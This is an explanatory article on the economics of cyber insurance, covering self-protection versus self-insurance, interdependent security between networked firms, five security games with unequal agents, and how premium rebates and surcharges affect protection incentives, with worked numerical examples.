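# Cyber insurance and self-protection in networks of unequal agents

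## Protecting, limiting damage and buying cover: the basic choices

Cyber insurance is a contract in which an insurer pays some or all of the loss from a computer breach, such as a data theft or a ransomware attack, in return for a premium. Security software companies began offering it in the late 1990s, in packages put together with insurers, and AIG and others later sold it on its own (Bolot and Lelarge 2008, *Cyber Insurance as an Incentive for Internet Security*). *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, a modelling study of how insured firms spend on security, gives an estimate of about $6 billion for the world market in 2019.

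Economists are interested in these contracts partly because networks link their users' risks. A company that leaves a server unpatched endangers its suppliers and clients as well as itself, so anything that changes how much companies spend on security also changes the danger to others. Researchers disagree about how insurance affects that spending. Some argue that insurers can push customers to improve their security. Others argue that competing insurers leave networks less secure than they would be without insurance, and still others think the effect depends on what insurers can observe and what the law lets them charge.

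An agent is any decision-maker in the network, such as a firm, a household or the operator of a machine. Network security is measured by the average probability of a breach across the network, and a lower probability means a more secure network. Welfare is the total well-being of all agents after protection costs, premiums and losses, plus insurers' profits. A network can become more secure while its welfare falls, if its members spend more on preventing breaches than the breaches would have cost them.

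### Three things an agent can do

The vocabulary comes from Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker's 1972 paper *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. Loubergé (1998) writes in *Risk and Insurance Economics 25 Years After* that it may count as the first theoretical work on risk management.

Self-protection, or simply protection, is spending that lowers the probability of a loss. A burglar alarm does this for a house, and a firewall or prompt patching does it for a computer. Self-insurance is spending that lowers the agent's own loss once the bad event has happened, as a sprinkler system does in a fire and backups do after an intrusion. Despite the name, no insurer takes part. In market insurance, a company takes on the loss for a premium, as with a homeowner's fire policy. Capital One, an American bank, held $400 million of such cover against cyber losses when a breach in 2019 affected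 100 million people. Its deductible, the part of the loss it had to bear itself, was $10 million.

Disconnecting a computer from the network makes a breach both less likely and less damaging, as Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) point out in *Secure or Insure?*, and Bolot and Lelarge concede that the distinction between protecting and limiting damage is somewhat artificial. It is still useful because the two kinds of measure differ in who benefits. A patch that keeps a worm off one machine also stops that machine from infecting its neighbours, whereas a backup helps only its owner. Economists call an effect of one agent's choice on others an externality when the agent neither pays nor receives anything for it, and protection usually has a large one.

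### What cover is worth to one agent

A risk-averse person will accept a guaranteed sum of less than $50 instead of a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, even though the toss pays $50 on average. The same dislike of uncertainty makes people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics gives the example of a merchant with a 2 percent risk of losing a $1 million shipment. The expected loss is $20,000, which is also the fair premium. An insurer might charge $25,000 to cover its offices and staff. A merchant who cared only about averages would refuse, but a risk-averse merchant would accept if removing the uncertainty was worth at least the extra $5,000. An agent's risk premium is the most it would pay above the expected loss.

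Written out, for an agent with wealth w, a possible loss L and a probability of loss p, the highest acceptable premium m solves

p·u(w − L) + (1 − p)·u(w) = u(w − m),

where u measures how much the agent values a given level of wealth. Risk aversion means that u rises ever more slowly as wealth grows, so each dollar counts for more when the agent is poor. It follows that m is larger than pL, and the difference between them is the risk premium. Insurance can exist only where the insurer's running costs fit inside that difference. Even then the customer may not want full cover: as Loubergé recounts, Jan Mossin showed in 1968 that a risk-averse buyer who faces a percentage mark-up on the fair premium does best to leave part of the risk uninsured.

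The risk premium also affects what protection is worth. If a measure lowers the probability of loss, an uninsured agent gains the fall in expected loss, plus any fall in the risk premium or minus any rise. As an illustration, the risk premium for a loss of 100 with probability x can be approximated as 25x(1 − x). The variance of the loss is proportional to x(1 − x), and the 25 reflects how strongly the agent dislikes variance. The risk premium is zero when the loss is impossible or certain, and reaches its maximum of 6.25 when the odds are even.

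### How insurance changes the other two choices

Ehrlich and Becker studied how the option to buy cover affects an agent's spending on protection and on limiting damage, which they called self-insurance. They found that self-insurance and market insurance are substitutes, so more of one means less of the other. Both reduce the agent's net loss in the bad event, so the agent chooses whichever does so at lower cost. Suppose a backup system costs 5 a year and would save 50 in a breach. If the yearly probability of a breach is 0.05, an insurer charging fair premiums will cover the same 50 for 2.50, and the backup is a poor buy. At a probability of 0.2, the cover costs 10 and the backup is the better buy. The fair premium falls as breaches become rarer but the cost of the backup does not, which is why Ehrlich and Becker found that rare losses favour market insurance.

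In their model, the agent pays for self-insurance in advance, as with a sprinkler. But much of the damage control in a cyber incident happens afterwards, when the victim hires forensic experts, lawyers and recovery firms. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* accounts for this and finds that cover usually lowers spending on prevention and raises spending on clean-up, because the insurer reimburses part of the clean-up bill. So the substitution result holds for backups bought beforehand but can reverse for help bought after the breach.

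Protection is the harder case because insurance has two opposing effects on it. An uninsured agent protects to make the bad outcome less likely, and keeps spending until another dollar would not lower the odds enough to be worth it. Insurance narrows the gap between the good and bad outcomes, which weakens the motive to protect. But if the premium falls as protection rises, the agent gains a new motive. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes Ehrlich and Becker on both effects and sets out the equations.

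Suppose patching cuts the probability of a breach from 0.4 to 0.2, and a breach causes a loss of 100. For an uninsured agent, patching lowers the expected loss by 20 and, by the risk premium formula, lowers the risk premium from 6 to 4, so it is worth 22. With full cover at a premium that is the same whether or not the agent patches, patching is worth nothing to the agent. With full cover at a fair premium that depends on patching, the insurance premium falls from 40 to 20, so patching is worth 20 and the motive to patch is only slightly weaker than without insurance.

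If patching instead cuts the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the expected loss again falls by 20, but the risk premium rises from 4 to 6 because the outcome is less certain. Patching is worth 18 to the uninsured agent and 20 to the insured one, so here insurance increases protection. This fits the condition that *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* attributes to Ehrlich and Becker, that cover complements protection when the probability of loss is large. With the formula above, insurance increases protection when the probabilities before and after patching add up to more than one, and reduces it when they add up to less.

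Grossklags and colleagues overstate this result when they describe market insurance and self-protection as complements without adding a condition. When a loss is fairly rare, agents may buy fair cover and also protect themselves, but the cover does not add to their motive to protect. All of this depends on the premium responding to protection, which Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, call "rather unlikely" for typical American health policies, where insurers set premiums for a whole community and do not monitor individual effort. An insurer with good information could also go beyond fair pricing and practise premium discrimination, charging unprotected agents more, and protected agents less, than their expected losses would justify.

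Two information problems get in the way of such pricing. Moral hazard means that insured agents take less care because the insurer bears the loss and cannot fully see or control their care. Insurers respond by making customers bear part of the loss, through a deductible or a share of each claim. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) surveys the theory of which form works best. Adverse selection means that riskier agents buy more cover because the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. A single price for everyone then attracts costlier customers than the insurer planned for, and raising the price drives the safest away first.

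### When one agent's risk depends on another's

So far we have considered an agent alone, but an agent's risk can also depend on how well other agents protect themselves. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security* (published in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* in 2003), call this interdependent risk and use airline baggage to introduce it. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988 was in a bag that had started its journey in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. An airline can screen every bag that it checks in and still lose a plane to a bag from an airline that does not.

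Their model has two identical agents who care only about average outcomes and choose simultaneously whether to protect themselves at a cost c. An unprotected agent causes itself a loss L with probability p. Protection removes that risk entirely, but not the risk from the other agent, who, if unprotected, passes on a loss with probability r. A second loss adds nothing to the first, as when a plane has already been destroyed.

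If the other agent protects, protecting is the better choice when c is below pL. If the other agent does not, protecting costs c and leaves an expected loss of rL, while going without protection leads to an expected loss of pL + (1 − p)rL. Protecting is then the better choice only when c is below pL(1 − r). This threshold is lower because protection now removes only part of the risk.

Between those two thresholds each agent wants to do whatever the other does. Both protecting and neither protecting are therefore Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. Kunreuther and Heal use p = 0.2, r = 0.1 and L = 1,000, which put the thresholds at 180 and 200. If protection costs 185, an agent whose neighbour protects will also protect, because doing so avoids an expected loss of 200. If the neighbour does not protect, the benefit is only 180, so the agent does not protect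 either. Above 200 neither protects. Between 200 and 280 this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent's best choice is not to protect, but both would be better off if both protected.

Larger computer networks weaken the incentive to protect, because one infected machine can reach all the others. In a network of n computers, an agent protects its machine whatever the others do only if protection costs less than pL(1 − r)^(n−1). With the numbers above, this threshold falls from 180 for two computers to about 77 for ten, and it approaches zero as the network grows.

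Risks are interdependent when one agent's protection affects another's risk, and correlated when losses tend to strike many agents at the same time. If a cloud provider fails, all its customers lose service together, but none of them could have spared the others by patching, so their risks are correlated without being interdependent. In the airline case, risks are interdependent without being correlated, because one carrier's laxity endangers another but a given bag destroys only one plane. A computer worm produces both kinds of risk. Interdependence changes what an agent gains from protecting itself, while correlation mainly affects the insurer, who may face a great many claims in the same week.

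### Two firms without insurance

In this example, two firms cannot buy cover. An attacker breaches an unprotected firm directly with probability 0.4, and a breached firm infects the other with probability 0.5. A breach costs a firm 100, whether direct or caught from the other firm, and a firm never loses more than 100. Protection costs c and stops only direct breaches. An unprotected firm is therefore breached directly and infects the other with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the quantity written r above. Bolot and Lelarge model contagion in the same two steps. Unlike Kunreuther and Heal's agents, these firms are risk-averse, with the risk premium 25x(1 − x).

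If neither firm protects itself, each suffers a direct breach with probability 0.4. A firm that avoids a direct breach catches one from the other with probability 0.2. Each firm's total probability of a breach is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. The table shows what one firm bears in each situation.

| This firm | Other firm | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Risk premium | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
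| Protects | Protects | 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| Protects | Does not | 0.20 | 20 | 4 | c + 24 |
| Does not | Protects | 0.40 | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| Does not | Does not | 0.52 | 52 | 6.24 | 58.24 |

When the other firm protects, this firm compares c with 46. When the other does not, it compares c + 24 with 58.24, which means that it protects only if c is below 34.24. (Firms indifferent to risk would have thresholds of 40 and 32, so risk aversion helps a little.)

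A firm therefore protects regardless of what the other does if c is below 34.24, and never protects if c is above 46. In between, it protects only if the other does. Suppose c = 40. If both protect, each pays 40, and neither gains by stopping because going without protection would cost it 46. If neither protects, each bears 58.24, and neither gains by starting alone because that would cost it 64. Both firms are better off if both protect, and a believable promise to protect from either one would be enough to bring this about. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that a trade association could achieve this by making protection a condition of membership.

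At c = 50, a promise to protect no longer works. Each firm's cost is 50 if both protect and 58.24 if neither does, so each would still prefer that both protect. But if the other firm protects, a firm that doesn't protect faces a cost of only 46, so each has a reason to break its promise and neither protects.

The pair's total costs are 2c if both firms protect, c + 70 if one does and 116.48 if neither does. The total is lowest with both protected when c is below 58.24, and with neither protected when c is above it. So when c is between 46 and 58.24, protecting both firms would lower the total, but neither firm ever buys protection. The gap of 12.24 equals the harm that an unprotected firm does to an unprotected neighbour, whose costs rise from 46 to 58.24. An unprotected firm does more harm, 24, to a protected neighbour, and it pays for the harm in neither case.

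When protection costs more than 58.24, forcing both firms to protect improves security but lowers welfare. At c = 65, such a rule would cut the probability of a breach from 0.52 to zero, but each firm would pay 65 to avoid a burden of 58.24.

The two firms' risks in the example are also correlated. Each has a 0.52 probability of a breach, so if breaches were independent, both firms would be breached about 27 percent of the time. Because infection spreads, both are breached 40 percent of the time. This correlation would matter to an insurer covering both firms, but not to the firms themselves, since each counts only its own loss.

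The analysis so far assumes that the attacker's probabilities are fixed and that firms are identical, and both assumptions are questionable. A real attacker may move from a protected firm to a weaker one, as happens in some of the five security games that Grossklags and colleagues analyse. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to agents who differ, and an example with two firms shows why differences matter. If protection costs firm A 50 and firm B 30, B protects whatever A does and A never protects. A then bears 46 and B bears 30 + 24 = 54, a total of 100. If A also protected, the total would be 80. A would lose 4 and B would gain 24, so B could pay A to protect and leave both better off, provided B could check that A had really spent the money on protection.

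## How unequal agents secure a network when no insurer is present

The members of most networks differ in what they pay for protection and how much they have to lose, as a bank and a household do. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) modelled such networks in *Security and Insurance Management in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents*. "Insurance" in the title means self-insurance, such as backups, and their "insurance premium" is the price of the backups.

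The payoff of agent i is

U_i = M_i − p_i·L_i·(1 − s_i)·(1 − H) − b_i·e_i − c_i·s_i.

Agent i has starting wealth M_i, is attacked with probability p_i, and faces a loss L_i if the attack succeeds. The agent chooses a protection level e_i and a self-insurance level s_i, each between 0 (none) and 1 (full). Full protection costs b_i and full self-insurance costs c_i. The joint protection level H is also between 0 and 1 and depends on everyone's choices. An attack that arrives succeeds with probability 1 − H, and self-insurance then removes the share s_i of the loss, whatever the other agents have done.

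Agents in this model care only about averages, so p_i and L_i matter only through their product, the expected loss. The examples below use an expected loss of 100, which could be a 50 percent chance of losing 200. Costs rise in proportion to effort, so agents mostly choose all or nothing. No agent buys both full protection and full self-insurance, since complete backups leave it with no loss to prevent. Self-insurance thus displaces protection, because an agent with good backups has no reason of its own to patch, although its neighbours would still benefit if it did. Real firms usually use some protection and some self-insurance, and newer models, such as the one in *Strategic Risk Reduction* (2026), allow the two to interact.

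The five games differ only in H.

| Game | Joint protection level H | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The average of all agents' levels | An attacker tries to slow a BitTorrent download, whose speed depends on all the machines sharing the file |
| Weakest link | The lowest level in the network | One weak password lets an intruder inside a company's perimeter |
| Best shot | The highest level in the network | A censored document stays available as long as one machine storing it survives |
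| Weakest target, without mitigation | 0 for the least protected agent, 1 for all others | A spammer takes over whichever computers are easiest to break into |
| Weakest target, with mitigation | The least protected agent's own level for that agent, 1 for all others | An attacker exploits one known flaw, and a patch for it exists |

The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed total effort, weakest link and best shot in 1983 as ways of providing public goods. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang added the two weakest-target games. The game can change as security improves. For example, two computers exchanging data are in a weakest-link game until both are well secured. An attacker may then target the routes between them, which makes it a best-shot game if the routes are redundant.

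### Total effort

In a network of N agents, one agent that protects itself raises the average level of protection by only 1/N. This reduces its own expected loss by a fraction 1/N, so protection is worthwhile only if it costs less than this reduction. With 50 agents and an expected loss of 100, it must cost less than 2.

Suppose protection costs each agent 10 and full self-insurance, in the form of backups, costs 60. If all 50 agents protected themselves, no attack would succeed. But any one of them could save 10 by stopping and would lose only 2, so nobody protects themselves. Everyone buys backups for 60 instead, and every attack succeeds.

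If protection costs less than 2, the outcome depends on what the other agents do. A protected agent still bears an expected loss of 2 for every other agent that is unprotected, whereas self-insurance removes the whole loss at a fixed price. When agents are identical, full protection is the only equilibrium if self-insurance costs at least 98 more than protection. If the difference is smaller, everyone protecting and everyone self-insuring are both equilibria. The agents in a pair also mostly make the same choice, unless their costs are extreme. In that case, an agent with cheap backups and expensive protection self-insures, while its partner, with expensive backups and cheap protection, protects.

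One agent's decision to protect can lead others to do the same, depending on what self-insurance costs them. Consider five agents with expected losses of 100 and protection costs of 10, all self-insured at first. Protecting costs an agent 10 plus 20 for each unprotected neighbour, or 90 at the start. If one agent starts to protect, perhaps because a regulator demands it, the cost of protecting falls to 70 for the other four. If self-insurance costs each of them 85, all four switch. If it costs one of them 85 and the other three 45, only the agent at 85 switches. Protecting then costs the remaining three 50, so they stay self-insured.

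Grossklags and colleagues conclude that unequal agents resist such chain reactions, whether towards protection or away from it. They rank agents by (c − b)/pL, the amount by which protection is cheaper than self-insurance as a share of the expected loss. For a chain of K agents, the printed condition is that the highest and lowest shares among those who follow the first agent must differ by less than K − 1. This rules nothing out, because the shares of agents who might switch all lie between 0 and 1. The cause is an algebraic slip, in which the factor N/(N − 1) in one equation becomes 1/(N − 1) in the next. With the correct factor, the shares must differ by less than (K − 1)/N.

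Even the corrected condition is necessary but not sufficient. The chain that stopped had shares of 0.75 and 0.35, a gap well within the limit of 0.8. Differences among agents can also keep a chain going. If self-insurance costs the four followers 85, 65, 45 and 25, protection costs them 70, 50, 30 and 10 when their turns come, so they all switch. If self-insurance cost all four the average of 55, nobody would follow the first agent. The outcome depends on how the agents' costs are spaced, so the claim that unlike agents are more stable does not hold in general.

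### Weakest link

In a weakest-link network, protecting oneself better than the least protected member is a waste of money. An agent therefore either matches the lowest level among the others or drops protection and self-insures. Matching a lowest level of e costs b·e and leaves an expected loss of pL(1 − e), while self-insurance costs c. If protection costs less than the expected loss, matching is the cheaper choice when

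e > (pL − c)/(pL − b).

Take three agents who each have an expected loss of 100 and a protection cost of 30, and whose self-insurance costs 60, 70 and 80. The formula gives them thresholds of about 0.57, 0.43 and 0.29. All three must start above 0.57 to keep protecting, because below that level the agent with the cheapest self-insurance switches to it and stops protecting. At a common level of 0.5, for example, matching the others would cost that agent 15 for protection and 50 in expected losses, which is more than the 60 it would pay to self-insure. Once it stops, the lowest level in the network is zero, so protection is useless to the other two and they self-insure as well. Together the three pay 210, when full protection would have cost them 90.

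Starting above 0.57 does not guarantee a good result either. If all three agents start at 0.6, they stay there because none can raise the minimum alone, and each bears 18 + 40 = 58 instead of 30. Grossklags and colleagues call this outcome a full protection equilibrium, which is misleading because the agents settle at the lowest starting level.

Suppose a fourth agent joins, with an expected loss of 100, a protection cost of 50 and a self-insurance cost of 40. Its threshold is 60/50 = 1.2. Protection levels cannot exceed 1, so no starting level is high enough to make it protect itself. Even if the other three protect fully, the fourth will pay 40 for backups rather than 50 for protection, and the others must then fall back on backups too. The four pay 250 in total, against 140 if everyone protected. One agent whose self-insurance is cheaper than its protection is always enough to rule out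 full protection. A payment of a little over 10 would make the fourth agent willing to protect itself, which would save the other three 120 between them.

Large networks are more likely to contain such an agent. If one agent in twenty is of this type, a random network of 50 includes at least one about 92 percent of the time. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags and colleagues described a related problem for identical agents. Full protection is an equilibrium, but a slight doubt about the others can destroy it. Suppose protection costs 30, self-insurance costs 60, and each agent believes that any other has a 1 percent chance of failing to protect. With 35 others, an agent still protects itself. With 36, the expected cost of protecting rises just above 60, and the agent self-insures. In a network of unequal agents, full protection may fail even without such doubts.

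In *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang ran a pilot laboratory study of a generalised weakest-link game. Participants experimented with their settings and rarely converged. This is limited evidence, but it suggests caution about predictions that assume everyone calculates a threshold and acts on it.

### Best shot

In a best-shot network, one fully protected agent makes everyone safe. An agent whose protection costs less than self-insurance protects itself only if the highest protection level among the others is below 1 − b/pL. Otherwise it free-rides.

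By the usual definition, identical agents have a protection equilibrium when protection costs less than both self-insurance and the expected loss, although Grossklags and colleagues reported that none exists. In this equilibrium, one agent protects, the rest do not, and nobody gains by changing only its own choice. However, identical agents have no way to settle who the protector will be. If they all decide at the same time, they all protect, then all stop because the others are protecting, then all start again.

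Differences between agents can lead one of them to secure the network for the rest. Suppose protection costs each agent 30, and one agent has an expected loss of 100 while the others each have an expected loss of 20. Only the agent with the large loss has a reason to protect, so it protects and the others rely on it.

When agents differ less sharply, the network may never settle. Grossklags and colleagues show that if starting levels are random, the chance of reaching an equilibrium with one protector falls towards zero as the network grows. In a large network, at least one agent almost certainly starts at a high level, so all agents see a reason to free-ride and stop protecting at once. This result depends heavily on agents moving simultaneously. If they revised their choices one at a time, the last agent still protecting would notice that nobody else was and would continue.

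### Weakest target

A weakest-target attacker targets only the least protected agent. Without mitigation the attack always succeeds, and no stable set of choices exists. The target can escape by protecting itself slightly more than the next least protected agent, which then becomes the target and does the same. If all agents reach full protection, they are all attacked because none is less protected than the others, so each would be no worse off spending nothing. The argument holds whether the agents are identical or different.

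The only equilibria here are in mixed strategies, meaning that agents choose their protection levels at random from a particular distribution. For identical agents, the probability that an agent relies on self-insurance alone is

1 − (c/pL)^(1/(N − 1)).

With self-insurance at 60 and an expected loss of 100, the chance that an agent does not protect is 40 percent in a group of two, about 5.5 percent in a group of ten and 1 percent in a group of fifty. Larger groups therefore protect more, because each agent has a better chance that someone else will be the target. This is the reverse of what happens in the total effort and weakest link games. They protect more than is good for them as a group. For unlike agents, Grossklags and colleagues expect that the mixed equilibrium has no workable formula.

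With mitigation, the attack may fail if even the weakest agent is fairly well protected. Full protection by everyone is then an equilibrium if no agent finds self-insurance cheaper than protection. As in the weakest-link game, one agent with cheap backups is enough to destroy this equilibrium, but the mechanism is different. That agent drops its protection and becomes the target. The others then cut their own protection to just above zero, so the target can escape at almost no cost, and the leapfrogging begins again.

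In these games, an agent that protects itself harms others by diverting the attacker to them, whereas in most models it helps them. *A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games* (Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan, 2014) points out this difference and adds that displacement is hard to observe because researchers seldom know what attackers want. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) applies similar logic to an attacker who chooses among defenders that differ. It also argues, by analogy rather than from a solved model, that organisations invest too little in pooling their warning signals.

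All five games treat the network as a single pool, so an agent's position makes no difference. Some recent work gives each agent its own neighbours. In *BRAID* (2026), agents have their own costs and benefit from their neighbours' protection. A neural network learns to predict the Nash equilibrium directly from the game's parameters.

### Adding an insurer

Agents who care only about average outcomes have no use for market insurance. Johnson, Böhme and Grossklags, in *Security Games with Market Insurance* (2011), therefore made the agents risk-averse and let them buy cover. Risk aversion alone does not have a simple effect on security. According to *Strategic Risk Reduction*, Dionne and Eeckhoudt found in 1985 that it affects self-insurance more dependably than protection.

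The 2011 model covers only the weakest-link game, and its agents are identical. The insurer charges a fair premium and knows exactly how well each agent protects itself. The loss and an agent's initial wealth are both set to 1, and agents value wealth by its logarithm, so they will not accept any chance of ending up with nothing. Without market insurance, an agent always takes some precaution, and if the cost of self-insurance, c, exceeds the attack probability, p, it may buy a partial amount, p/c. Doing nothing is therefore never an equilibrium, though it often is for agents who care only about average outcomes. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a breach would take all of an agent's wealth.

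When market insurance is available, there can be more than one equilibrium in which all agents make the same choice for the same costs.

| What every agent does | When it is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Protects fully | b is no more than c or p |
| Self-insures fully, with no protection | c is no more than p |
| Buys full market cover, with no protection | p is no more than c |
| Splits the loss between self-insurance and market cover, with no protection | c equals p |
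| Protects at a partial level e and buys full market cover | b is no more than p, and be + p(1 − e) is less than c |

Market insurance replaces expensive self-insurance and suits rare losses, as Ehrlich and Becker found for a single agent. Full protection is still possible under essentially the same condition as before, so fair insurance does not rule out the best outcome in this model.

Insurance supports protection in only one case, when agents combine partial protection with full cover. Suppose p is 0.5, protection costs 0.2, self-insurance costs 0.4, and the agents have settled at a protection level of 0.6. Each still faces a 20 percent chance of a ruinous breach and cannot reduce it alone. Without an insurer, each agent's best response is to drop protection and self-insure, which raises the probability of a breach to 50 percent. With an insurer, each agent keeps protection at 0.6, paying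 0.12 for it and a fair premium of 0.2, a total of 0.32, and the breach probability stays at 20 percent. The agents would still be better off with full protection, which would cost only 0.2 and prevent every breach.

This depends on the premium responding to protection. An agent that stops protecting saves 0.12, but the insurer sees this and raises its premium from 0.2 to 0.5. If the insurer could not see it, every agent would stop protecting and keep the 0.12. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and note that with a mark-up on the fair premium, agents would combine partial cover with partial self-insurance.

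They did not study unequal agents, but their logic applies to the four agents of the weakest-link example. The fourth can self-insure for 40, while any mix of protection and fairly priced cover would cost it at least 50, so it would still self-insure instead of protecting. That leaves the lowest protection level at zero, which makes a fair premium for the other three 100. Their backups cost less than that, so fairly priced insurance would change nothing in this network.

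### Advice, defaults, agreements and rebates

Without an insurer, outsiders' options depend on the game. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, give the example of a company that orders every employee to protect fully. In a best-shot setting this wastes money, and staff may come to ignore the rule. They cite a 2007 survey in which 35 percent of white-collar employees admitted to breaking security policies.

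The mildest remedy is advice. Grossklags and colleagues cite experiments by Brandts and MacLeod in which players tended to follow an outside arbiter's recommendation when it did not clash with some other obvious choice. Users may, however, see a security company's advice to buy its own product as advertising. Advice suits cases where agents would protect themselves if they expected the others to, as in the three-agent network above. It can't change the behavior of the fourth agent, which is already doing what is best for itself.

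Defaults work because people seldom change them. Microsoft shipped Windows XP in 2001 with its firewall switched off, and after the Blaster worm it made "fully enabled" the default with Windows Server 2003. The OpenBSD operating system starts with all non-essential services disabled. Secure defaults are particularly useful in a weakest-link network because they raise the starting level of protection, which determines whether agents keep protecting or give up.

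The effect of a binding agreement depends on the game. In the total effort example with 50 agents, protection costs 10 and returns 2 to the agent that buys it. If six agents agree to protect, each gets back 12, which is enough when the only alternative is to do nothing. But an agent can also self-insure with backups for 60, and with only six protectors each signer pays 10 and still expects to lose 88. Protection becomes cheaper than backups only when 26 agents sign, more than four times as many.

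A one-sided commitment can be useful in best-shot and weakest-target games. If an agent in a best-shot network credibly announces that it will not protect itself, another may invest in protection instead. In a weakest-target network, the others learn from the same announcement that this agent will be the one attacked, which it might accept if its backups are cheap. Grossklags and colleagues consider binding announcements largely ineffective in the weakest-link game, though such announcements can bring agents to full protection when all of them would prefer it.

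The remaining option is a financial incentive, such as a discount from an internet provider for subscribers who can show that they protect their machines. *Nudge* (2010) compares rebates combined with penalties, which are based on outcomes, with cost subsidies, which are based on effort. In a weakest-link network, a subscriber could be penalised for a neighbour's weak password if payments are based on outcomes, whereas a subsidy depends only on what the subscriber does.

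A subsidy of 11 would lower the fourth agent's cost of protection from 50 to 39, just below the 40 it pays for backups. Full protection would then be an equilibrium, but the agents would reach it only if they all started above a level of 0.98. Even if protection were free, the fourth agent would still prefer its backups unless the others started above 0.6. A subsidy would therefore need to come with something that raises the starting level, such as a secure default.

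## The case that insurance makes networks more secure

Supporters of cyber insurance think an insurer could both fund a subsidy for protection and police an agreement to protect. It already collects money from all its customers, so it can charge careless ones more and careful ones less. It also pays for breaches, which gives it a reason to check who is careful.

### A price on poor protection

The standard statement of this view is *The Economic Case for Cyberinsurance* (2005), by Kesan, Majuca and Yurcik. They argue that insurance increases spending on security, that insurers looking for benchmarks will help establish standards of good practice, and that a market for passing on these risks raises welfare by correcting a market failure. They conclude that insurance is the "preferred market solution" for managing such risks. Insurance could raise welfare even if it did not improve security,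 since a risk-averse firm gains from cover whether or not it protects itself better.

The security argument relies on premiums that rise with risk. An unpatched server costs its owner nothing until something goes wrong, but the owner pays a higher premium every year. Böhme argued in *Cyber-Insurance Revisited* (2005) that premiums that differ by risk give people a reason to invest in secure technology. He also wanted manufacturers to be liable for faults in their products. Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan, in *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, trace the demand for cover to growing Internet risk and the need to comply with new corporate legislation.

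An early objection was that insurers cannot cover a risk that nobody can measure. Yurcik and Doss concede in *CyberInsurance* that new attacks are by definition unknown, and that it is hard to value stolen data that trade secret law does not protect, but they think insurers can cope. Bolot and Lelarge add that some damage is discovered long after the attack, and that newly discovered flaws can change the risk suddenly. They reply that insurers cover warships in wartime, so Internet risks can hardly be uninsurable in principle.

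### Why fair premiums are not enough

Bolot and Lelarge modeled this argument, and the two firms from the earlier example can illustrate their model. Without insurance, each firm protects itself regardless of what the other does if protection costs less than 34.24, never protects itself if it costs more than 46, and does the same as the other firm if the cost is in between.

Now suppose that the law requires both firms to buy full cover. The insurer can see whether each firm protects itself. Bolot and Lelarge think that in practice a firm's premium has to depend on its own behaviour only, so their insurer assumes the worst about the neighbour. With a direct breach probability p of 0.4, a contagion probability q of 0.5 and a loss L of 100, the premiums are

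protected: pqL = 20

unprotected: (p + (1 − p)pq)L = 52.

An insured firm compares c + 20 with 52, so it protects itself only if c is below 32. This limit is lower than either limit without insurance. At c = 40, for example, two uninsured firms might both protect themselves, but two insured firms never will.

Moral hazard is not the cause, because the insurance premium responds fully to protection here. As with a single insured agent, full cover removes the part of the motive to protect that came from disliking uncertainty. For a firm with an unprotected neighbour, that part is 2.24, the amount by which protection lowers its risk premium.

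### The rebate and the surcharge

Bolot and Lelarge's remedy is premium discrimination. The insurer lowers a protected firm's premium by γ and raises an unprotected firm's premium by γ. This widens the gap between the premiums by 2γ and raises the limit from 32 to 32 + 2γ.

| Arrangement | Premium if protected | Premium if unprotected | A firm protects itself if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | none | none | 34.24, or 46 if the other firm protects |
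| Compulsory cover, no rebate or surcharge | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Compulsory cover, rebate and surcharge of 7 | 13 | 59 | 46 |
| Voluntary cover, rebate and surcharge of 7 | 13 | 59 | 45.24, or 46 if the other firm protects |

With γ = 7 and compulsory cover, each firm does better by protecting itself at any cost up to 46, whatever the other firm does, so the outcome in which neither protects is no longer an equilibrium.

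Bolot and Lelarge give the combined rebate and surcharge as p²qL, which comes to 8 here and would raise the limit only to 40. That is correct for firms indifferent to risk, but for risk-averse firms the total has to be 14, because the formula leaves out the risk premium of 6 on a 0.4 chance of a breach. Huang and Cornell (2025), who also study compulsory cover from a single insurer in *Cyber Protection Strategies*, likewise find that the effect of premium discrimination depends on agents' attitude to risk.

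At c = 40 both firms protect themselves, there are no breaches, and the insurer keeps the 26 it has collected. Each firm pays 53 in all, less than the 58.24 it would bear if neither protected but more than the 40 it would pay if the two coordinated without an insurer. Compared with the case where neither protects, security improves and welfare rises by 36.48. The insurer takes 26 of that gain, leaving the firms less than a third.

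A larger γ can lead firms to protect themselves at costs between 46 and 58.24, where a promise between them would not hold. Setting γ at 13.12 gives premiums of 6.88 and 65.12 and moves the limit on protection costs to exactly 58.24. Lelarge and Bolot proposed insurance for this kind of result, as a way to bring investment to the socially efficient level, in *Economic Incentives to Increase Security in the Internet* (2009). The insurer could also set γ too high. With γ = 17, the gap between the premiums is 66, and firms with a protection cost of 65 would protect themselves even though the pair would be better off if neither did.

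Each unit of γ moves the limit by the same amount whether or not a firm is in a network. Contagion lowers the limit for a firm in a network, so Bolot and Lelarge conclude that insurance is relatively more effective where risks are interdependent.

### When firms can refuse cover

If insurance is optional, a firm can avoid the surcharge by going without it. When its neighbour is unprotected, having neither insurance nor protection costs the firm 58.24, slightly less than the surcharged premium of 59. The firm therefore compares c + 13 with 58.24, which lowers the limit on c from 46 to 45.24.

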